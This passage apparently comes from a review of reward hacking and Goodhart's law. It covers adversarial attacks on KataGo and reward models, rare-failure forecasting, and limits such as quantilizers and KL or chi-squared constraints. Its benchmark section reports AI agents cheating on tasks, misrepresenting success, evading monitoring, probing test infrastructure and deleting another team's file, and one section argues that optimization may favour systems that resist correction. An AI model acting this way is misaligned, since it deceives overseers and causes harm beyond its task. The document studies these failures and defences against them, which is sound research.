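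The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. After training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

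Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the search against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and found an adversary that instead lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. The new adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% against the original program at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

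Even amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's predicted chance of victory typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. After studying the adversary's games, an expert player on the team used the same strategy to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. This is the best evidence for adversarial search because the method found a serious failure that years of ordinary use had missed, and people could understand how it worked.

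### Do the repairs hold?

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same trick.

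Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on positions from known attacks. The second was nine rounds of finding an attack and then repairing the program. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the architecture. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

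| Defence | New adversary's trick | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | Gets the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

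The adversaries took much less computation to train than the programs they beat: 6% as much for the one behind the two-stone trick, 26% for the last one in the series, and less than 5% for the separately trained one. The defences still had some effect, since the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits.

After nine rounds, the defended program could beat every earlier adversary in the series. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, location and the stones inside. People find these differences minor and can defend against all versions equally well, but the program had not learned the general idea. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, and that the difficulty is generalizing to new ones.

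Researchers disagree about whether enough training would eventually remove such weaknesses. In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep irregularities that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work given a large enough model and enough data. The image results support Christiano's view, while the Go results so far support Yudkowsky's. However, Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo impractical to exploit.

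### Searching for the flaws in a reward model

A reward model's failures are harder to recognize than a lost game of Go, because no rule decides whether an answer is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to decide. They train an adversary by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target model scores highly and the other model scores badly. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the other model's, the adversary earns

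$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

as long as $R_1$ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and a lower reward otherwise. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so a low score from the second model counts for more than a high one from the target.

With λ = 2, an answer that scores 1.2 from the target and −2 from the other model gets a reward of 5.2. An answer that both models overrate, with a score of 3 from each, gets −3. The adversary therefore learns to avoid errors that the two models share, even though an optimizer could exploit them.

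The search works very well where the errors are not shared. In a test with a gold model as the true reward, the adversary fooled the target on all 128 prompts, with answers whose gold scores were far below normal. Policies that had just been optimized for too long fooled it on only 8% of prompts, even by a looser standard. The adversary also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. The largest had 340 billion parameters, while the adversary started from a model with 8 billion. Some of the answers that fooled them had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

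Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each labeling an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their adversary no longer succeeded. This is weak evidence on its own, because the defended Go programs also beat the adversaries they had trained against but lost to new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a different optimizer from the one that had found the flaws, provides better evidence. It could run for three times as many steps against the repaired reward models before reward hacking appeared.

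In the same experiments, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary answers (−0.05). Among the adversary's answers, which caused much more disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement may therefore be more useful for finding bad answers to train on than for penalizing every answer during optimization, as pessimism does.

### How hard the tester has to search

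Searching as hard as the optimizer turns out not to be enough, even when both search in the same way. Let the tester examine N candidates and the optimizer later examine M from the same source, each with the same chance p of being a failure. The chance that the tester finds no failure but the optimizer meets at least one is

$$(1-p)^N\left[1-(1-p)^M\right].$$

The tester would probably find a common failure, and neither of them would find an extremely rare one. The danger lies in between, and for the worst value of p, the chance is

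$$\left(\frac{N}{N+M}\right)^{N/M}\frac{M}{N+M}.$$

This is 25% if the two budgets are equal. It falls to 3.5% if the tester searches ten times as much as the optimizer, and to 0.4% if she searches a hundred times as much. It rises to 72% if she searches a tenth as much.

The optimizer can usually search more than the tester can, because a reward model may score millions of answers during training, while people have to check at least some of the tester's findings. The tester can make up for this by aiming at failures directly instead of waiting for high scores to lead to them, which is how small adversaries beat programs that had used far more computation. The calculation above then no longer applies, because she and the optimizer are drawing from different sources. If her search finds nothing, that is evidence only about the kinds of failure it was good at finding.

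Repairs also can't catch up with attacks quickly. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to train the program to withstand them. They suggest developing search methods that need less computation, so that a defender can train on a much wider range of attacks.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A tester who can't find every failure may still be able to estimate how likely the remaining ones are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would output a particular token, which stood in for a failure, when given random text from a precisely defined source. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To check the estimates, they ran each model on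 about 4.3 billion inputs, but the estimation methods could use only 65,536.

One group of methods, importance sampling, makes the failure more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate. For example, if a failure occurs only when two particular tokens appear in two particular places, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the failure has a probability of one in a million. A sample of 65,536 random inputs would contain no example about 94% of the time. If the tester changes the input distribution so that each token appears half the time, a quarter of the inputs cause the failure. Each of these inputs was originally less likely by a factor of 500 × 500, so she counts it as 0.000004 of a failure. Her estimate is a quarter of that, or one in a million, which matches the true probability. In practice, the tester doesn't know which tokens matter, so Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients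 to shift the distribution towards inputs that make the target output more likely.

The other group extrapolates from the model's internal activations. In one method, the tester records the final activations for ordinary inputs and splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. She then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, so she can estimate the probability of a failure that none of the real inputs caused.

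Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. But importance sampling has to find real examples of the failure, so it fails in the same cases as adversarial search. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because a developer could use it to train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure that nobody has managed to produce.

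Extrapolation from activations works only if the two parts are independent, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias when activations do not follow a normal distribution. If each part is extreme in one case out of 1,000, assuming independence gives an estimate that both are extreme in one case out of a million. If they always become extreme together, the true rate is one in 1,000, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000.

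### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

A tester can also extrapolate from the most worrying cases in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability p that a given query makes a model behave in an unwanted way. Even a tiny p can be measurable. For example, a tester can calculate the probability of one exact output by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token in it.

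They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the share of queries above a high score often falls exponentially as the score rises. If so, the highest score among n queries grows linearly with log n, and the tester can extend that line to the number of queries she expects after release.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst has 10⁻⁴. Roughly one query in 100 then has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. When the share of queries becomes ten times smaller, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4. Equal steps on the ψ scale multiply the exponent by a constant, here 2/3, so the forecast continues as follows.

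| Queries | Exponent | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A behaviour that almost never appeared in the test would appear about once in every 15 tries on the worst of a million queries. However, the forecast is sensitive to the data. If the worst query in the test had an exponent of 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for a million queries would fall to 1.3%. A tester should therefore fit the line to more than two points. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast the emergence of unwanted behaviours over up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries.

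The method assumes that the worst cases continue the pattern of the merely bad ones. That assumption fails in the toy system with one flawed answer in 1,000, where extrapolating from the errors of ordinary answers would not reveal the flawed one. Extrapolation also assumes that new queries come from the same source as the test queries, and an optimizer violates that assumption.

### Predicting which failures training will amplify

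Sometimes the untrained policy already produces the failure, and the developer needs to know whether optimization will make it more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, test this for robots whose reward model scores camera images of each attempt. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points.

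The usual checks would have missed this. Success was rising, so a chart of true reward would not have shown a peak. Robometer also separated successes from failures well overall, with an AUROC of 0.85, but most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognize. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer attempts was only 0.54.

Luo and colleagues explain the rise with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. It multiplies the probability of each attempt τ under the initial policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

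$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, because the many attempts that made no progress pull the overall average down.

The table is a rough calculation from their published averages. It assigns every attempt its group's average score and sets β to 0.6, which gives about the success rate that training reached.

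| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Factor | Predicted share | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 2.91 | 27.5% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 2.76 | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.35 | 51.0% | 47.6% |

The prediction has the right direction but is somewhat too low for the wrong drawer. Real training also creates behaviour that the initial policy did not have, and the formula cannot include it.

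To predict which failures training will amplify, the developer runs the initial policy, labels each outcome, scores every attempt and compares the average score for each outcome. If a failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace, training will probably amplify it. This check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The researchers found that its predictions held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The check predicted amplification in one of three arrangements, where the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, that share fell to zero.

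The check also led to a fix. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer attempts then scored below the average attempt (0.19 versus 0.27), and training no longer amplified the failure in simulation or on a physical robot.

However, someone has to think of the failure first, and the initial policy has to produce it often enough to measure. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear in only about 5% of batches of 512.

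### A fixed set of scenarios

Testers often run every new model through the same scenarios instead of searching for each model's failures separately. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test averages results over 25 scenarios, and the company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

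Such a test is good for comparisons because every model faces the same tasks. A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The average can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%.

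The percentages don't transfer to other tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them, and of agents evading monitoring in about another 2%. On cybersecurity tasks, one earlier audit found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful ones under ordinary instructions. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the rate, but the remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions online to probing the test's infrastructure.

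Fixed scenarios have the same weakness as a fixed adversary in Go. A low score shows only that a model handles those 25 situations well, and a developer who trains against similar situations can lower the score without fixing the general problem.

### Proving that no failure remains

Formal verification can prove that no input in a given set causes a failure, which search can't do. It calculates limits on the network's output over the whole set at once.

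Suppose a tiny network takes one input x between 0 and 2 and outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). A quick method finds the range of each term separately. The first is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the output must be between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but wider than necessary, because both terms depend on x and can't reach their extremes independently. An exact method splits the problem at x = 1. The output equals x below that point and 1 above it, so the true range is 0 to 1. Each max(0, ·) unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of these units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although a good program can rule out most without checking them.

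*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave exact proofs for small networks that advised aircraft on avoiding collisions. Larger networks require weaker guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. If that label leads by enough, no small alteration to the image can change the result. This guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because the lead is estimated by sampling. The method works for networks of any design. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of test images against any alteration of size less than 0.5, on a scale where two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart.

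Even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement of what to prove. For an aircraft network, engineers can write down which advice is wrong in which situation. A developer could prove that a reward model's score never rises by more than a set amount when an answer gets longer. But she has no formula for whether an answer deserves its score, and if she had one, she could optimize the formula directly instead of training a reward model.

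## Limiting the optimizer when the boundary cannot be located

Every method described so far needs evidence about where a model goes wrong, such as labelled answers, a warning signal or failures found by a search. Some researchers think this evidence will always be incomplete for general-purpose AI. They want to limit the optimizer instead, so that errors nobody has found can do only limited damage.

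### The case against locating the boundary

*Take Goodhart Seriously*, by Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David, argues from four premises.

1. Training never fully achieves its objective. A network has limited capacity, learns from a finite sample and stops before it reaches the best possible solution. Each of these leaves some error.
2. The objective differs from what the developer wants. Training requires an explicit function, while human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases open. A reward model trained on people's judgments is one more approximation.
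3. Whether strong optimization does harm depends on the tail of the gap between proxy and goal, meaning how common extreme errors are compared with extreme successes.
4. Nobody can write the goal as a formula, so nobody can know the tail of that gap.

Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They also consider harm the plausible default, because a general-purpose system's errors can grow in every respect that the proxy does not constrain. They expect the harm to become irreversible in systems that act on their own. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so optimization would favour systems that resist correction. A developer could not then find the breaking point by trial and error, because the harm from passing it could not be undone.

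The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they establish only that some error exists. A small error may be harmless, so the argument depends on the tail.

### When extreme errors outnumber extreme successes

The third premise comes from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an independent error and ask what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the top fraction α of options by proxy score and makes α smaller and smaller.

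| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the average of a random choice |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy remains an excellent guide |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. The harm in the third row arises because, under a power law, errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Suppose errors above any level x average 1.5x, and a developer keeps only options that score above 3. An option worth 1 needs an error above 2 to be kept, so its error then averages 3 and its score averages 4. A worthless option needs an error above 3, so its score averages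 4.5. Among the options she keeps, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

In this setting, harm can begin when α, the fraction of options selected, falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, selection should be no stricter than the top 48%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule does not carry over to other distributions. In an example where both goal and error followed power laws, the rule gives a threshold of about one option in 256, but harm began at about one in four million.

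El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error's distribution depends on the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selecting for higher scores drives the goal towards minus infinity. The error's tail is thickest for the worst options, so the highest scores come from them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption of independence. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the top scores falls to zero, a case they call benign. In another of their examples, a thinner error tail leads to a lower average goal among high-scoring options. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. If the chance of an error above x falls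 as 1/x², options that score above 100 have an average goal of about 1/10,000. If it falls as 1/x⁴, the average is about 1/100,000,000. Even a developer who knew the tail of the error would still need to know how error and goal are related.

### Finding a threshold without a formula

Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the fourth premise. People can recognize a bad answer without a formula for a good one, and labelled answers are enough to locate some thresholds. HedgeTune uses such labels to estimate the best number of candidates, and Gao and colleagues' curve for searches of up to 1,000 candidates predicted the results at 60,000. The tail theorems mostly describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict. A threshold at one option in four million does not matter to a developer who samples 100 answers.

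Measurements cover only the optimization strengths and kinds of error that the developer sampled, and any extrapolation assumes something about the tail. Errors that the judge misses don't show up in the labels. If crossing a threshold causes irreversible damage, nobody can safely measure the threshold by crossing it. These problems are much more serious for a highly capable agent than for a reward model that ranks a hundred summaries.

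The proposed remedy has a similar weakness. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot improve past a certain point. Choosing either requires some idea of how far away the breaking point is, which, by their own argument, the developer doesn't have, so she needs a limit that holds wherever the errors are.

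### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a limit. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that the developer trusts to be safe on average, such as the trades that people ordinarily make. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, every action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and all other actions become impossible. No action's probability P(a) grows by more than a factor of 1/q. For any cost c that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore

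$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

If ordinary trades do an average of $10 of damage to others, a quantilizer's trades with q = 0.01 do an average of at most $1,000. If one ordinary trade in ten million causes a crash, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's trades does. If the developer has an upper limit on the average harm from the base distribution, she can choose q to match the harm she is willing to accept, without knowing which trades are dangerous or why.

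In the toy system where one answer in 1,000 has a hidden flaw, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a flawed answer 10% of the time. Its expected quality is about 1.2, compared with 1.3 for best-of-n with the optimal n and −2.3 for best-of-1,000. With q = 0.001, it would pick only flawed answers. The choice of q still depends on how common the flaw is, but not on what it looks like.

Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can select an answer only if that answer is among the n candidates, so the answer's probability is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. This limit is useful against very rare failures but not against ordinary mistakes. The table assumes a reference policy that errs 2% of the time.

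| Candidates | Upper limit on the error rate | Error rate if the proxy prefers every error to every right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 20% | 18% |
| 50 | 100% | 64% |
| 100 | None | 87% |

A developer who can accept a 5% error rate could guarantee it only by sampling at most two candidates. With a good proxy, the true error rate might fall well below 2%, but the guarantee does not depend on the proxy's quality.

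The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe if most of the heap is sound, but the paper leaves open where such a trusted distribution would come from. If the base actions come from human demonstrations, *When to use quantilization* adds that the reward must account for mistakes the demonstrators often make. The reward may omit unusual failures, but good performance cannot be assured if it also omits common ones.

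Repeated choices weaken the limit quickly. An agent that picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as under the trusted base. The developer can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under an additional assumption about the costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The limit also weakens with each round if a developer retrains a model on its own selected answers and treats each new version as the trusted base.

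### Rare failures under a KL limit

Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence from the reference policy, which restricts rare events much less than a quantilizer does. Suppose the reference policy fails once in a million answers, and optimization raises this to once in 100. The failure is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a far larger KL divergence, 4.6 nats, but could not have raised the rate above one in 10,000.

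A KL limit can fail completely when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose an answer from the reference policy has a 1/x³ chance of a proxy reward above x. A new policy could draw 1% of its answers from those with rewards above 1,000, which the reference policy produces once in a billion tries, and leave the rest unchanged. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Drawing one answer in 100,000 from those with rewards above a million gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the high scores come from errors in the proxy and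 true quality has a light tail, the new policy is hardly better than the reference policy. If rewards were instead exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 12 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases, but heavy tails don't seem to explain today's overoptimization.

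Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains it instead. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed, and only answers of middling quality have any error. The error averages zero, has a light tail and varies more than quality does. Selecting very strictly for high scores yields answers of average quality, because large errors produce more extreme scores than good answers do.

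A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

A KL limit keeps a policy close to the reference policy, but developers want it to behave like people they trust. A language model's original training only teaches it to imitate people's writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to a model trained by imitation while behaving in ways no trusted person would.

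A careful imitator has to leave some probability for behaviour it has never seen, especially in new situations. One hypothesis is that a person behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then does whatever maximizes reward. Until the event occurs, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the hypothesis that the person always behaves normally, so an ideal Bayesian imitator that favours simple explanations still gives it some weight. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, that weight is about one in a million. A policy that behaves as this hypothesis predicts then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues.

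More training data makes some events familiar but barely helps, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event rises extremely slowly as the data grows. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment that used the language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and a simulated student. An agent played the teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget to establish mutual silence, and continuing the silence used almost none. A language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model's to this agent's 89% of the time. Even agents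 with a budget of 10 nats lost 85% of their comparisons.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the policy had probably moved further from real people than from the model that imitates them. With the same total budget, silence was at least as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones. The 20-nat limit averages only 0.08 nats per token, so a per-token limit can look strict while allowing behaviour to change completely. The experiment confirms that optimization can amplify simple, unlikely patterns, but it does not confirm the theory's assumption that reward-maximizing behaviour is itself simple to describe, because silence was simple for other reasons.

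Quantilizers have the same weakness if their base distribution is an imitation. If the imitator gives a probability of one in 10,000 to something a person would never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it 1% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the person, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and another gives them 70%, 0% and 30%. The imitator takes A 70% of the time and asks for help the other 30%. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator is never more likely than the real person to take any given action. A KL limit relative to this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute or approximate this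 imitator for a large model while keeping the guarantee.

### A limit based on the proxy's correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ². This equals C − 1, where C is the concentration measure from Huang and colleagues' case for pessimism. It therefore grows in proportion to how many times likelier an outcome has become, whereas the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that increase. If optimization raises the probability of a failure from one in a million to one in 100, the chi-squared divergence is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats.

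Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that proxy and true reward have a correlation r above zero under the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise its average error by more than √((1 − r²)χ²), so

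$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

A quantilizer has χ² = 1/q − 1, which makes the bound easy to calculate. The results below are in standard deviations and assume a normally distributed proxy with r = 0.9.

| Fraction q | Proxy gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
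| 5% | 2.06 | 1.90 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 4.34 | None |

The developer can therefore choose a limit from a single number, a correlation that she can estimate from the reference policy's ordinary behaviour. Missing a rare flaw causes only a limited error in that estimate. In the toy system, she would estimate a correlation of about 0.71 from a sample without any flawed answers, when the correct value is 0.65.

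If the right-hand side of the inequality is positive and the estimate of r is correct, the true reward has improved. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy will reach a positive value. The reference policy always has a value of zero, so an optimizer that maximizes this bound can at least avoid doing worse. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as doing worse than the reference policy, which is a lenient standard if that policy is poor.

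They also compare the states a policy reaches, not just its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions.

The table shows the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

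| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on states and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

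Both limits prevented the collapse seen without a limit, and the chi-squared limit did better on every task, though only slightly for language model answers. These results use the strength of each limit that scored best on the true reward, which a developer could not observe. Estimating how far a policy's states have moved also requires training an additional network, which can make errors. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and applies robust optimization, which optimizes for the worst case among correlated rewards.

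### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A developer can also let an agent act freely in familiar situations and have it ask a person when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that training data cannot settle every case. If a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter, nothing in its training shows whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral.

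Trial and error can't settle such cases safely. Plaut describes a choice between two actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to none. An agent can only find out which is which by choosing, and it can't undo the choice. Learning theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that agents can recover from any mistake.

Plaut and colleagues drop that assumption and give the agent a mentor it can ask what to do. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks when its situation is too unlike any it has seen. They prove that both the number of questions and the regret, the total reward lost compared with the mentor, grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million.

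The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The agent must therefore still locate the boundary, one situation at a time. In tests on the video game in which an agent ran past the coin, standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent was unsure of its next action worked better, as did a small chance of asking at every step. The small chance was enough because an agent that had missed the coin kept playing until it eventually asked. It would not help if pursuing the wrong goal did immediate harm.

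When no mentor is available, an agent can stop instead. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving software tools and told them when to quit. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. They did not test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the safety gain may not have come from the option to quit.

Plaut concedes that an agent with the wrong goals might avoid asking. He proposes that the developer make the agent uncertain about its objective during training, which would give it a reason to ask. In response to the objection that people can't answer every question, he says developers should not use agents for high-stakes work that they cannot at least partially supervise.

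### The cost of a fixed limit

Limits on optimization also block useful results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and the resulting loss of performance is likely to outweigh the benefit.

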